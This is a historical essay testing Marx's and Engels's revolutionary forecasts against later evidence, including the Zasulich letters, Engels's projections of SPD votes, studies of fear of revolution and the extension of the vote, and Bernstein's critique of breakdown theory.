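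Marx was more excited in private. In his *Letter to Friedrich Adolph Sorge, September 27, 1877*, written while Russia was struggling in a war against Turkey, he told Sorge, a comrade in New Jersey, that this time the revolution would begin in the East. Russia won the war a few months later and had no revolution until 1905.

In February 1881 the revolutionary Vera Zasulich wrote to Marx from Geneva that Russians who called themselves Marxists were declaring the peasant commune doomed because "Marx says so". She told him that whether they were right was a matter of life or death for her party. If the commune could develop into socialism, she wrote, revolutionaries should devote themselves to freeing it from taxes and officials. Otherwise they could only estimate how many decades the peasants would take to lose their land, and spread propaganda among urban workers.

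Marx's first draft of a reply to Vera Zasulich, printed with her letter in *The Marx-Zasulich Correspondence* (1942), runs to several pages. He argued that capitalists in the West had replaced one kind of private property with another, but Russian peasants had never owned their land privately, so the same argument did not apply to them. Russia had also imported railways, steamships and banks without spending centuries inventing them, and he asked why the commune could not adopt modern machinery in the same way. Peasants already worked together on some meadows and drainage schemes, and the flat land suited machines. He thought the main danger was the state, which was draining the communes through taxes to support railways, banks and speculators. In the reply he sent, which was a few paragraphs long, he limited the "historical inevitability" of his account to western Europe and called the commune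 a possible basis for Russia's renewal, if the pressures on it were removed first.

*Marx on Russia* (2010) rightly treats the exchange as a denial that Marx's theory could predict Russia's future, but it goes too far in concluding that he did not regard the theory as a general predictive one at all. In the first draft, Marx also wrote that capitalism in western Europe and America was in a crisis that would end only when capitalism was eliminated. His case for the commune depended partly on this forecast, because he thought the near end of capitalism elsewhere gave Russia a chance to skip it. Although he had become less certain how poor countries would develop, he was still as certain as before that capitalism would end in rich ones.

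### The preface of 1882 and Engels's afterword

In January 1882 Marx and Engels made the Russian forecast public in a preface to a new Russian translation of the Manifesto. A revolutionary group, the People's Will, had killed Tsar Alexander II the year before, and his son was living under heavy guard in the palace at Gatchina. Marx and Engels called the new tsar a prisoner of war of the revolution and described Russia as "the vanguard of revolutionary action in Europe". They wrote that the commune's common ownership of land might serve as the starting point for communism if a Russian revolution became the signal for a workers' revolution in the West, so that the two complemented each other.

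After Marx died, Engels set a stricter condition for socialism in Russia. In an 1894 afterword, *Marx, Chernyshevsky, and Economic Stages in Russia*, he pointed out that communes had existed for centuries in many countries and had never developed into anything higher. Some fifty million Russian peasants lived in communes and had no idea how to run modern industry, and most communes no longer even farmed their land in common. He called it "an historical impossibility" for a lower economic stage to solve the problems of a much higher one. Western workers would first have to win and show how socialism worked, and he was certain that poorer countries could then take a shorter route to it. Without that victory, he concluded, Russia could not reach socialism from either the commune or capitalism. He still hoped that a revolution in Russia would spur the Western movement.

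### Where the revolutions happened

The fairest test covers countries whose own revolutionaries took power and then abolished most private capital. It leaves out East Germany, Poland, North Korea and other countries where communist rule depended on the Soviet army. The table gives income per head as a percentage of the American level in the same year, using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The figures for industry are rough and include mining and, in most cases, building. The Vietnamese figure counts only wage workers, not artisans.

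| Country | Revolutionaries took power | Income per head, % of US level | Workers in industry, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1917 | 28 (1913) | about 9 (1913) |
| Yugoslavia | 1945 | 16 (1950) | about 10 (1931) |
| China | 1949 | 5 (1950) | 7 (1952) |
| Vietnam | 1945 in the north, 1975 in the south | 7 (1950) | about 2 (1929) |
| Cuba | 1959 | 21 (1950) | 20 (1953) |
| United States | – | 100 (1913) | about 30 (1913) |
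| Britain | – | 93 (1913) | about 44 (1913) |
| Germany | – | 69 (1913) | about 41 (1913) |
| France | – | 66 (1913) | about 32 (1913) |

All four countries that Engels named had more than twice Russia's income per head before the First World War, and none of them abolished private capital. Russia in 1913 was poor even by the standards of Engels's time. On Maddison's figures, its income per head was about a third below Britain's in 1850 and close to Germany's in that year. Countries that had revolutions later, such as Laos, Mozambique and Ethiopia, were poorer still.

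Czechoslovakia is the closest to an exception, because Czech industry was among the most advanced in central Europe. The Communist Party won 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946 and seized full power in February 1948, more than two years after Soviet troops had left. But Soviet influence over the region makes it doubtful that the revolution came from within.

Germany, one of the most industrial countries in the world, had the best chance of proving Engels right. In November 1918, after defeat in the war, sailors and workers overthrew the emperor and set up councils in most large towns. The workers could have taken power, but a month later delegates to the councils' national congress rejected a constitution based on council rule by 344 votes to 98 and chose an elected parliament.

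Poverty alone did not cause revolution either, since most poor countries never had one. Except in Cuba, the revolutions in the table came during or just after a war or foreign occupation that had broken the old state. Theda Skocpol, an American sociologist, argued in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) that the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions happened when pressure from stronger foreign powers crippled a farming state and peasants then rose against their landlords. Her explanation fits the table much better than a theory based on industrial workers. China's communists lost most of their support in the cities in 1927, when their former Nationalist allies turned on them, and they won the country with a peasant army.

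In Russia, industrial workers took the lead in Petrograd and Moscow. Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Bolsheviks (the party that took power there), later gave figures showing that plants with more than 1,000 workers employed 41% of Russian industrial workers but only 18% of American ones. The Bolsheviks took power eight months after the fall of the tsar, so the order of events was close to what the Manifesto had predicted for Germany. In *Results and Prospects* (1906), Trotsky had argued that workers could come to power in a backward country sooner than in an advanced one. A Marxist could therefore predict where revolution would come first, but only by giving up the order of countries Engels had set out in 1847. The Italian socialist Antonio Gramsci greeted the events of 1917 as a revolution against Marx's *Capital*.

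The forecast that revolution would go fastest in the most industrial countries was wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later made it one of his main examples of Marxism's failed predictions.

### Whether the 1882 preface was a correct forecast

Readers sympathetic to Marx often cite the 1882 preface as a forecast of 1917. It named the right country, which very few people in western Europe would have chosen. But when Marx and Engels called Russia the vanguard, they were describing what they thought was already happening. The police broke up the People's Will within about two years, and the revolution came 35 years after the preface, under a different party and during a world war.

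By 1882 Marx and Engels had at various times expected the revolution to start or succeed in England, France, Germany and Russia, which left few large European countries where an outbreak would have contradicted their forecasts.

The rest of the preface is conditional, and the condition mostly failed. The Russian Revolution did serve as a signal, in that revolutionaries in Germany, Austria and Hungary copied its councils. The Hungarian soviet republic lasted 133 days in 1919, and no workers' government in the West abolished private capital. So nobody can say whether the commune would have led to communism if the West had followed. (The commune itself survived longer than Engels expected. Peasants revived it when they seized the landlords' estates in 1917, and ten years later communes held most of the peasant land in Russia. The Soviet government abolished them from 1930, as it forced the peasants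 onto collective farms.)

Engels's stronger claim of 1894, that Russia could not reach socialism without a workers' victory in the West, is easier to test, but the result depends on what socialism means. If it means public ownership and planning, he was wrong, because the Soviet government ran nearly all of industry that way for about sixty years. If it means the classless abundance described in *Principles of Communism*, the Soviet record is consistent with his claim. Shortages were chronic, party officials became a ruling group, and private capital returned in the 1990s. This looks rather like the shared poverty that *The German Ideology* warned about. The Soviet case is weak support for the theory, though, because no rich country tried the same thing for comparison.

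The preface was right about the country but wrong about the timing and about what would happen next in the West.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

One explanation for why the West did not follow is that Marx was right about the danger, but governments and employers saw it too and removed the cause. Engels later gave a narrower version of this explanation, attributing England's calm to the concessions its manufacturers had made.

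The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made a related argument in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), where he examined why actions so often have results that nobody intended. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists the causes Merton identified, including ignorance, error and the pressure of immediate interests. Merton added public predictions to these causes. Unlike an astronomer's forecast about a comet, a forecast about society may change what people do and so prevent its own fulfilment. Later writers call this a self-defeating prediction.

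Merton's main example of a prediction that helped prevent its own fulfilment was Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread the forecast, which helped persuade workers that they bargained from a weak position alone. They formed unions, which slowed or stopped the trends Marx had predicted.

Whether Marx's forecast defeated itself depends on who reacted, and to what. In Merton's account, workers responded to socialist teaching, but in the accounts that economists and political scientists have tested, governments responded to the danger of revolt, which they could see without reading Marx. Britain's first large extension of the vote came in 1832, when Marx was 14. The prime minister, Earl Grey, had told Parliament that the principle of his reform was to prevent the need for revolution. If a government reforms because of riots, Marx's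 forecast left out something that was already happening rather than defeating itself.

Later in the century the forecast may have had more influence, at least in Germany. Bismarck told the German parliament in 1884 that the modest progress made in social reform would not exist if there were no Social Democrats and many people did not fear them. The Social Democrats took much of their doctrine, and some of their confidence, from Marx.

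### Fear of revolution and the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), asked why a rich minority would give poorer people the vote when it could pay them off. They argued that the poor cannot trust a promise of future payments. The poor can threaten a revolution only at certain moments, such as a slump or a lost war. A frightened government may offer them money, but it will be tempted to stop paying when the danger passes. Votes are harder to take back, and they let the poor set taxes themselves.

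Suppose a revolution would gain the poor 40 over ten years, after allowing for the destruction. The rich can hand over at most 10 a year, and will do so only in years when a revolution is possible. If one is possible this year and has a one in five chance of being possible in each later year, the poor can expect 10 now and 18 over the next nine years. That total of 28 is less than 40, so they revolt. With the vote, they could raise 6 every year, or 60 in all, so they would accept the vote instead of revolting, and the rich would lose 60 but keep their property.

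If the chance of danger in each later year is instead four in five, payments alone are worth 82, and the rich can buy peace without giving up political control. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist movement in Europe and introduced social insurance early, did not become a full democracy until 1918–19. They suggest that the workers' threat was so constant that promises of welfare were believable.

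Acemoglu and Robinson supported the model with histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where the main extensions of the vote came at times of unrest. For Britain, they also cited estimates that income inequality rose until about 1870 and then fell after the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Other historians doubt those estimates, and timing alone cannot rule out other causes. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians with few voters could win by handing out favours, while a larger electorate would push them to provide services such as clean water and sewers.

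Events outside those four countries fit the model too. In April 1893 strikes led by the Belgian Workers' Party forced parliament to give the vote to all men over 25, though men with property or education got one or two extra votes. In Russia the tsar conceded an elected parliament during the revolution of 1905. In June 1907, once the danger had passed, the government rewrote the electoral law in favour of landowners, which gave Russian workers good reason to distrust later promises.

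But a threat may also lead a government to take votes away. After socialists won by-elections in Paris in March and April 1850, the conservative majority in the French parliament passed a law that took the vote from about three million of the country's nearly ten million voters. Marx described how good trade and an army of 150,000 men in Paris kept the city's workers quiet. A ruling class confident of its soldiers may prefer repression, so Acemoglu and Robinson's argument applies only where repression looks difficult or risky.

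### Measuring the threat

To test across many countries whether fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote, researchers need a measure of that fear. A country's own riots are a poor measure, because a government that reforms early may have none, and one that looks ready to give way may attract more. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. The Dutch and Belgian governments could learn something about their own danger from a rising in Paris, but they did not cause it. If fear produces reform, countries should extend the vote more often after upheavals in neighbouring countries.

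Aidt and Jensen tested this on two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that reforms tended to follow revolutionary events nearby. They also found some evidence that wars led to reform. An earlier version, *Workers of the world, unite!*, found little support for the rival view that the vote spreads as countries modernise. That finding fits poorly with the views of both Marx and more optimistic theorists, who expected political change to follow economic development.

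The Dutch case shows how the threat of revolution might produce reform. In March 1848, after revolutions in Paris and several German states, King William II suddenly accepted a liberal constitution, and said he had gone from conservative to liberal in a single night. But the news from Paris also encouraged Dutch liberals, and the data cannot easily separate the effect of the king's fear from the effect of their hope. In the 2014 version of their paper, Aidt and Jensen claim only that their evidence is "consistent with" the threat hypothesis.

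A later study by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), comes closer to showing people's motives. It compares English constituencies at the election of 1831, a few months after farm labourers had rioted across the south of England. Places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The voters there were mostly men of property, so they seem to have backed reform because they feared revolution.

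### Social policy after 1917

The Russian Revolution made the threat of revolution much more believable, since a party had now carried one out. In *Reforming to Survive*, a study of how governments responded, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the Bolshevik victory and the founding of the Communist International (Comintern) in Moscow in March 1919 made labour movements bolder and more capable, and also changed how governments interpreted strikes and demonstrations. Lenin claimed that month that the Soviets had "won all round the world".

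Rasmussen and Knutsen began with Norway, where the radical wing of the Labour Party won control in 1918 and took the party into the Comintern the next year. They used archives to trace how fear of revolution grew among the Norwegian elite, who made concessions in response. Parliament made the eight-hour day law in 1919.

They then compared countries, judging how credible the threat of revolution was partly by whether a country's revolutionaries had representatives at the Comintern meeting of 1919. Governments that faced a greater threat by this measure expanded social policies more than others did, and some of the differences lasted for decades. The concessions, shorter hours and better insurance, went mainly to urban workers, which makes sense if governments were trying to calm the people most likely to revolt.

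The measure is crude because attendance was partly a matter of chance. Few delegates could get through the blockade around Russia in 1919, and many of those present already lived there. Countries with revolutionary delegates also tended to have strong labour movements, which might have won the same benefits through elections and strikes. The Norwegian archives help because they show what politicians and employers feared at the time. Together, the studies make a good case that fear of revolution was one cause of voting rights and social insurance in Europe, but they do not show how much it mattered compared with war, party competition or ordinary trade union work.

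### What reform explains

If this is right, Marx and Engels were correct that industry would create a working class strong enough to frighten property owners into giving up money and power. That was not obvious in 1847, when British workers had just spent years petitioning for the vote without success. The revolution in Russia may have made revolution in the West less likely, the opposite of what Marx and Engels envisaged in their 1882 preface.

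Marx and Engels expected concessions to lead to the end of private property. In *Principles of Communism*, Engels listed twelve measures for a workers' government, including progressive income tax, heavy inheritance taxes, a national bank and free schooling for every child. He wrote that after the first serious attack on private property, workers would be "forced to go ever further" until the state held all capital. Most western European countries adopted several of these measures over the next hundred years and then stopped. Workers used the vote mainly to tax and regulate capital. Even the SPD, whose vote had grown at almost every election since 1890, left most industry in private hands when it came to power in 1918.

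The argument that reform prevented revolution can also become an excuse. A defender of the forecast could claim that concessions must have averted revolution in any country that didn't have one, and nobody could prove otherwise. The argument is convincing only where separate evidence shows that a government feared revolution and made concessions because of it, as in Britain in 1831 and Norway in 1919.

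There is much less evidence of this kind for the United States, which was also on Engels's list. Most white men there could vote before large-scale industry arrived, so fear of factory workers cannot explain why they got the vote. The federal government introduced old-age pensions and unemployment insurance only in 1935, about fifty years after Germany's first social insurance laws. By 1913 the United States was the richest and largest industrial economy in the world. Its Socialist Party's best result in any presidential election was 6% of the vote, in 1912.

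## Engels's calculation from German election results

In the 1890s Engels used the steep rise in the vote of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) to forecast when the party would be strong enough to take over the country. He relied more on election results than on a theory of capitalism. Because he gave numbers and dates, and the government published every election result, this forecast is the easiest of all to check. It combines three claims: that the party's vote would keep growing, that votes would bring it power, and that power would let it end capitalism.

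### The votes Engels listed

Nearly all German men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament. Bismarck's Anti-Socialist Law banned the party from October 1878 to 1890, but socialists could still stand as candidates. In his 1895 introduction, where he admitted his errors about 1848, Engels listed the party's votes to show that the ban had failed. The table compares his figures with the official ones in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag*.

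| Election | Engels's figure | Official figure | Share of valid votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 102,000 | 124,000 | 3.2 |
| 1874 | 352,000 | 352,000 | 6.8 |
| 1877 | 493,000 | 493,000 | 9.1 |
| 1878 | – | 437,000 | 7.6 |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 312,000 | 6.1 |
| 1884 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 9.7 |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 763,000 | 10.1 |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 1,427,000 | 19.7 |
| 1893 | 1,787,000 | 1,787,000 | 23.3 |

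Engels left out the election of July 1878, when the party's vote fell by 11%. The Anti-Socialist Law came after that election, so it cannot explain all of the decline he blamed on it. He also slightly overstated the 1893 result by describing it as over a quarter of the votes.

A bigger problem was that Engels counted votes instead of shares of the vote. The socialist vote rose by 39% between 1884 and 1887, but turnout also rose, from about 60% to 77%, and the party's share hardly changed. Its share rose sharply only in 1890.

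### "A pure calculation of probability"

Engels was overjoyed by the German election of February 1890. In a letter to Marx's daughter Laura Lafargue, reproduced in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, he called election day the start of the German Revolution, though he conceded that the decisive crisis might be a few years away. The historian D'Elia argues that election results like these did the most to convince Engels that the SPD could take power without a period of middle-class rule first.

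In the autumn of 1891, in *Socialism in Germany*, an article for a French workers' almanac, Engels wrote that one could now fix the date of the party's victory "almost by mathematical calculation". He expected at least 2.5 million votes in 1895 and 3.5 to 4 million by 1900, out of ten million registered voters. He didn't think the party needed a majority of the electorate, because the other parties were divided and none of them had won more than 1.4 million votes in 1890. He argued that a single solid party with 2.5 million votes could force any government to capitulate.

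He also thought the votes understated the party's strength. Germans entered the army at 20 but could not vote until 25, and most of the party's recruits were young. He estimated that one soldier in five was already a socialist, and expected that share to reach one in three within a few years and a majority by 1900.

August Bebel, the SPD's leader, who was himself forecasting a collapse, reportedly told an audience that Engels had prophesied the end of bourgeois society for 1898. Engels corrected him in a letter of 24–26 October 1891 (*Engels to August Bebel*), writing that he had said only that the party might possibly come to power by then. If it did not, the old society could "vegetate on for a while", perhaps for a few decades, and he would be very cautious about predicting its fall. But he called his estimate of when the party might come to power "a pure calculation of probability according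 to mathematical laws".

This is a sensible distinction, since Engels could count votes but could not measure how much further capitalism could grow. He was less careful in stating his confidence. Earlier in the same letter, he reported telling the French that the party had an "almost absolute certainty" of coming to power within ten years. He gave no calculation for 1898, which fell between the elections then due in 1895 and 1900. Victor Adler, the leader of the Austrian party, asked him why he had chosen 1898 but never got an answer, according to Callesen's *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895*.

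Engels gave different dates in later statements. In May 1893 he told Le Figaro that the party might take over the government towards the end of the century. Seven weeks later, in the *Interview of Frederick Engels by the Daily Chronicle Correspondent*, he expected a majority between 1900 and 1910 if growth continued at its normal rate. In 1895 he wrote that by the end of the century the party would win over most small traders and small peasants and become the decisive power in the land, "before which all other powers will have to bow".

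Engels named two exceptions to his forecast. In 1891 he assumed peace, because he thought a war would bring either victory in two or three years or complete ruin for at least fifteen to twenty. In 1895 he added that a large-scale clash with the army, like the bloodshed in Paris in 1871, could halt the party's growth for some time. Neither a war nor such a clash happened before August 1914, so the exceptions cannot explain a failure by 1898, 1900 or 1910.

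### Extending the trend

The socialist vote grew from 550,000 in 1884 to 1,787,000 in 1893, a 3.25-fold increase in nine years, or about 14% a year (3.25^(1/9) ≈ 1.14). At that rate, it would have reached about 3.4 million in 1898 (1.787 × 1.14^5) and 6.6 million in 1903. A linear projection instead assumes that the party kept gaining about 137,000 votes each year. The official results in the table come from German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)*.

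| Election | Projected at 14% a year, millions | Projected at 137,000 a year, millions | Actual votes, millions | Share of votes, % | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 27.2 | 56 |
| 1903 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 31.7 | 81 |
| 1907 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 29.0 | 43 |
| 1912 | 21.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 110 |

Growing at 14% a year, the party would have won about 70% of all the votes in 1903. By 1912 it would have had 21.5 million votes in a country with 14.4 million voters. The straight line is much closer, at 17% too high for 1898, 5% for 1903 and 3% for 1912. Nobody could have known in 1893 that it would fit so well, but constant percentage growth was bound to fail eventually because the number of voters is limited.

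Engels's 1891 figures imply that the party's vote would grow by about 12% a year up to 1895 and by 7–10% a year after that. He therefore expected growth to slow, but not by as much as it did. The party passed 3.5 million votes only between 1907 and 1912, and by then there were over four million more voters than in 1890.

Engels could also have seen from the June 1893 election that the party's growth was slowing. In the *Figaro* interview he predicted that it would win 2.25 to 2.5 million votes, and thought it would have won 3.5 million if the election had come in 1895, a million more than his 1891 minimum. It won under 1.8 million. Growth in its vote had dropped from 23% a year between 1887 and 1890 to 8% between 1890 and 1893. Engels had the correct total by 1895, yet he still described the party's growth as being as steady and irresistible as a natural process.

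Engels was partly right that the SPD's vote would keep growing. The party won more votes at every election up to 1912, when it received more than twice as many as any other party. But its share rose only from 23.3% in 1893 to 34.8% in 1912, and at that pace it would have reached half the votes in about 1937.

### Why the share stopped climbing so fast

The SPD appealed above all to industrial workers, who made up only about 41% of working Germans as late as 1913. Even if all of them had voted for the party, it would have needed support from farmers, shopkeepers or clerks to win a majority. Engels knew this, so his 1895 forecast relied on the party also winning the support of small traders and small peasants.

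Many industrial workers were Catholics and voted for the Centre, the party that defended the Church's interests. In 1890 Engels believed the socialists had taken the 100,000 votes the Centre had lost in cities such as Munich and Cologne, and he expected Catholic farmers to desert it too if it moved closer to the government. Instead the Centre's vote grew from 1.3 million in 1890 to 2.2 million in 1907, and its share stayed at 19–20% through four elections before slipping to 16% in 1912. The SPD could win few of these voters, however fast industry grew.

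Callesen notes that Engels had also hoped to win the rural districts that supplied the core regiments of the Prussian army, but by 1893 he could see that the rural vote was growing more slowly than he had expected. In October 1895, two months after Engels died, the party congress in Breslau rejected a programme to protect small farmers. Many delegates objected that, according to Marxist theory, small farms would disappear, and that a socialist party should not promise to save them.

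The Breslau vote illustrates a more general difficulty. Przeworski, in *Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon*, suggests that any socialist movement that takes part in elections may have to seek support beyond the working class and fight for whatever short-term improvements are possible. A party that does this may win more votes but has less reason to insist on abolishing private property. In his projection, Engels treated all future votes as votes for the same programme.

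The electoral system explains why the party won so few seats, though not why its vote grew more slowly. The government never redrew the constituencies after 1867, when they had roughly equal numbers of voters. Retallack (2017), in *Die Vertretung der Wahlkreise bei Schluß des Reichstags 1911*, calls this "negative gerrymandering". People moved to the cities, and the districts that grew largest elected socialists. Engels complained in 1893 that Berlin had six deputies for over 1.5 million people, when the original rule of one per 100,000 would have given it about sixteen.

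A candidate also needed more than half the votes to win a district. If nobody got them, the top two went to a run-off, where the other parties could unite against the socialist. In 1893, by Engels's count, the SPD reached the run-off in 85 districts and won 20. *Elektorale Koordination, legislative Kohäsion und der Aufstieg der modernen Massenpartei* (Schröder and Manow, 2014) records the electoral alliances in every district from 1890 to 1912. On average, only about 30% of conservative and National Liberal candidates stood without an ally. The SPD rarely found one, because the other parties treated it as an outcast. In 1907 it gained about 250,000 votes but lost 38 of its 81 seats.

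Engels argued that a solid party could force a divided opposition to give way. His opponents were divided in 1890, but the SPD's growth gave them a reason to cooperate, which undermines his argument.

### From votes to power

Engels had said that 2.5 million votes would make any government capitulate. The SPD won 3 million in 1903, but the government did not capitulate. After the 1912 election, the party was the largest in the Reichstag but still had no ministers.

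More votes would not have changed this directly. The emperor chose the chancellor, and the Reichstag could reject laws and budgets but could not dismiss the government. Prussia, which contained about three-fifths of Germany's population, elected its own parliament under rules that gave far more weight to the votes of the rich, and the SPD won its first seats there only in 1908. Callesen points out that Engels did not think 51% of the votes would automatically bring power. Engels used elections largely to measure the movement's strength. *Marx and Engels's electoral strategy* also disputes the common view that he had come to accept a purely parliamentary road to power.

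If votes alone were not enough to bring the socialists to power, Engels's forecast depended heavily on the army. He assumed that socialists made up at least as large a share of soldiers as of voters, which would have made about a third of the army socialist by 1912. In August 1914 these men reported for duty. This does not show that they would have fired on German workers, and Engels had urged German socialists to fight if Russia attacked. But for more than twenty years after his forecast, the government had no serious trouble with the loyalty of its troops.

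The SPD entered government because Germany lost the First World War. At the end of September 1918 the army's commanders told the emperor that they needed an armistice, and wanted the Reichstag parties to share responsibility for it. Two Social Democrats joined the cabinet in October. On 9 November, with revolution in Berlin and soldiers refusing to defend the monarchy, the last imperial chancellor handed his office to the SPD's leader, Friedrich Ebert.

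The soldiers' behaviour resembled what Engels had described to *Le Figaro*, and Ebert was an obvious choice partly because his party had so many voters. But it took four years of war and a defeat to bring this about, and the party had last stood for election nearly seven years earlier. The claim that votes would bring power by about 1900, or even by 1910, was wrong.

### From power to the end of capitalism

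Engels told Bebel that within eight or ten years the party would recruit enough young technicians, doctors, lawyers and schoolmasters to run the factories and large estates for the nation. Its entry into power would then be natural, and the transfer fairly quick. In November 1918 the party gained a share of power. Ebert governed with a council of six socialists, three from the SPD and three from the Independents, who had broken with the SPD over the war. The council decreed an eight-hour day and votes for women, but it left the question of ownership to an elected assembly.

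Most of the old system's obstacles were gone by the election of January 1919. Everyone over 20 could vote, including women, and seats closely matched votes. *Reichstag von 1871 bis 1928* gives official figures of 11.5 million votes for the SPD and 2.3 million for the Independents, out of 30.4 million. Together they had 45%, so the SPD governed with the Centre and the liberals, and the mines and factories stayed in private hands. In June 1920 the SPD's share fell to 22% and it left the government. In 1928 the Social Democrats and Communists together won 40%. The socialist parties together never won a majority, which suggests that unfair constituencies had not been the only limit on their vote.

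In Engels's defense, he had warned Bebel that if war brought the party to power too early, the technicians would be its "chief enemies" and would deceive and betray it. Ebert's government did rely on the old officials and army officers. Germany in 1918 was therefore not strictly a test of what the SPD would have done after a peaceful victory with its own experts in place.

Sweden comes closer to the conditions Engels set. The Swedish Social Democrats took office in peacetime, after the election of 1932, and led the government for nearly all of the next 44 years. They won more than half the votes in 1940 and 1968. They built one of the most generous welfare states in the world and left most industry in private ownership. The claim that electoral power would end capitalism was wrong there too, even though the Swedish party held office far longer and won a larger share of the vote than the SPD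 ever did.

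## The collapse expected by the Second International

Engels had told August Bebel that he could calculate when the SPD might come to power, but not when capitalism would fall. Many socialists of the Second International expected the two to happen together, with their own party taking over when the capitalist economy could no longer continue. Socialists held this view, known as breakdown theory, for about twenty years before anyone tried to prove it with a worked model, and even then the models could not be used to date the collapse.

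### "It has only been postponed"

At the Erfurt congress in October 1891, Bebel told the delegates that bourgeois society was working so hard at its own destruction that the party need only wait to pick up the power as it fell. He was convinced that nearly everyone in the hall would live to see the party reach its final goal. He was 51 and died in 1913.

The programme the delegates adopted that week is more cautious. Karl Kautsky, who edited the party's theoretical journal *Neue Zeit*, drafted the theoretical half, and Eduard Bernstein, an exile in London, drafted the practical demands. The SPD's *Programm der Sozialdemokratischen Partei Deutschlands* states that economic development leads "with natural necessity" to the ruin of small businesses, and that crises become ever more extensive and devastating. Anyone could check these trends, but the programme does not predict that the economy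 will stop working. It states that the change to common ownership "can only be the work of the working class", which first has to win political power.

Kautsky was bolder in his book-length commentary of 1892, *The Class Struggle (Erfurt Program)*. He wrote that irresistible economic forces were leading "with the certainty of doom to the shipwreck of capitalistic production", and that the dissolution of capitalist society was only a matter of time. He still thought workers would have to carry out the revolution themselves.

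In 1896 the International's congress in London resolved that the economy was developing so fast that "a crisis may occur within a comparatively short time". It urged workers everywhere to learn how to run their countries' business. Bernstein explained in an article (translated in Tudor and Tudor, *Marxism and Social Democracy*, 1988) that the delegates had meant the final crisis, since workers would not need to study administration to prepare for an ordinary slump. The congress had passed the resolution together with others, without discussion.

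By 1911 Bebel expected the collapse to come from a war. That November, in a Reichstag debate on a colonial agreement with France over Morocco, he predicted that the powers would go on arming until one of them decided to strike before it became the weaker side. Sixteen or eighteen million men would then march against each other. He expected "general bankruptcy, universal impoverishment, universal unemployment, the great famine" to follow, and then the downfall of bourgeois society. Deputies had laughed at his predictions of collapse before, he said, but it would come, and "it has only been postponed". He told them that they, not the socialists, would cause it.

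### An outlawed party and one word in volume three

The idea of a collapse had taken hold under the Anti-Socialist Law of 1878–90. According to Tudor and Tudor, the party could not fight the army in those years, and terrorism would only bring more repression. It also could not transform society by winning seats in a Reichstag with so little power. Engels answered that capitalism's structural faults would get worse until it failed. He thought the party should use elections to survive, recruit and spread its ideas, and be ready to take power when the time came.

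Stedman Jones argues that this picture appealed to the party's leaders because it kept the prospect of revolution without making the party responsible for causing it. That seems right, since a deputy could talk of the end of the existing order without planning to overthrow it, and moderates and radicals could agree on contesting elections. This appeal does not count against the theory's truth, but it helps to explain why so many people believed it without proof.

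Bebel and other socialist leaders had looked to Marx for proof that capitalism would collapse. The first volume of *Capital* gave only the short passage on the expropriation of the expropriators, and they hoped for more from the unpublished manuscripts. In April 1885 Engels told Bebel that the material for the third volume completely overturned all previous economics. But the manuscript's chapters on the falling rate of profit did not settle whether capitalism would collapse.

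According to Stedman Jones, Marx wrote in this manuscript that capitalist production might be *erschüttert* (shaken). Engels, usually a scrupulous editor, changed the phrase so that capitalism would soon be brought to *Zusammenbruch* (collapse). German writers later named the theory *Zusammenbruchstheorie* after this word.

The change matters less than it may seem. Even in Engels's version, large capitals swallowing small ones would bring about a collapse only if other tendencies did not keep breaking capital up again. The dates are also a problem for Stedman Jones's claim that the theory originated here. Engels published the third volume in 1894, three years after Bebel's speech at Erfurt and two years after Kautsky's commentary. His wording gave a text to cite to people who already believed in the collapse.

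### Bernstein counts the firms

Bernstein was an unlikely critic, since he had edited the party's newspaper from exile during the ban and Engels had trusted him as a collaborator. From October 1896, a year after Engels died, he published a series of articles in *Neue Zeit* that questioned the party's expectations one by one. In January 1898 he turned to the prediction of collapse and tested it against the Prussian business censuses of 1882 and 1895.

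| Industrial firms in Prussia | Number, 1882 | Number, 1895 | Share of workforce, 1882, % | Share of workforce, 1895, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 755,176 | 674,042 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| 1–5 employees | 412,424 | 409,332 | 30.4 | 23.7 |
| 6–50 employees | 49,010 | 78,627 | 18.9 | 23.5 |
| More than 50 employees | 5,529 | 10,139 | 28.4 | 38.1 |

Bernstein accepted that large firms were growing fast, and put their share of output at nearly 60%. But medium-sized firms were growing too. Even small firms with three to five employees had increased their workforce by 18%, slightly more than the population had grown. In trade, firms with 6 to 50 employees had nearly doubled their staff, and medium-sized farms had gained land. He concluded that big firms were displacing people who worked alone or with one helper, but that businesses between these extremes showed no sign of disappearing.

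If a crash brought the SPD to power, the party would face hundreds of thousands of separate businesses. Bernstein thought it could not abolish capitalism by decree or do without it, and could not give owners the security they needed to keep producing. The French could abolish feudal dues in 1789 and sell off estates in pieces, but a factory stops working when it is divided. Bernstein expected "a colossal defeat" for any party that tried to abolish capitalism by decree. In the same article he wrote that the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and the movement everything.

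In *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899), Bernstein added figures on incomes. In 1854, 44,407 people in Prussia had incomes above 3,000 marks, out of a population of 16.3 million. By 1897–98 there were 347,328, nearly eight times as many, in a population that had about doubled. He argued that the number of property owners was therefore growing, whereas Marx had expected it to shrink. He also noted that one English sewing-thread company had over 12,000 shareholders.

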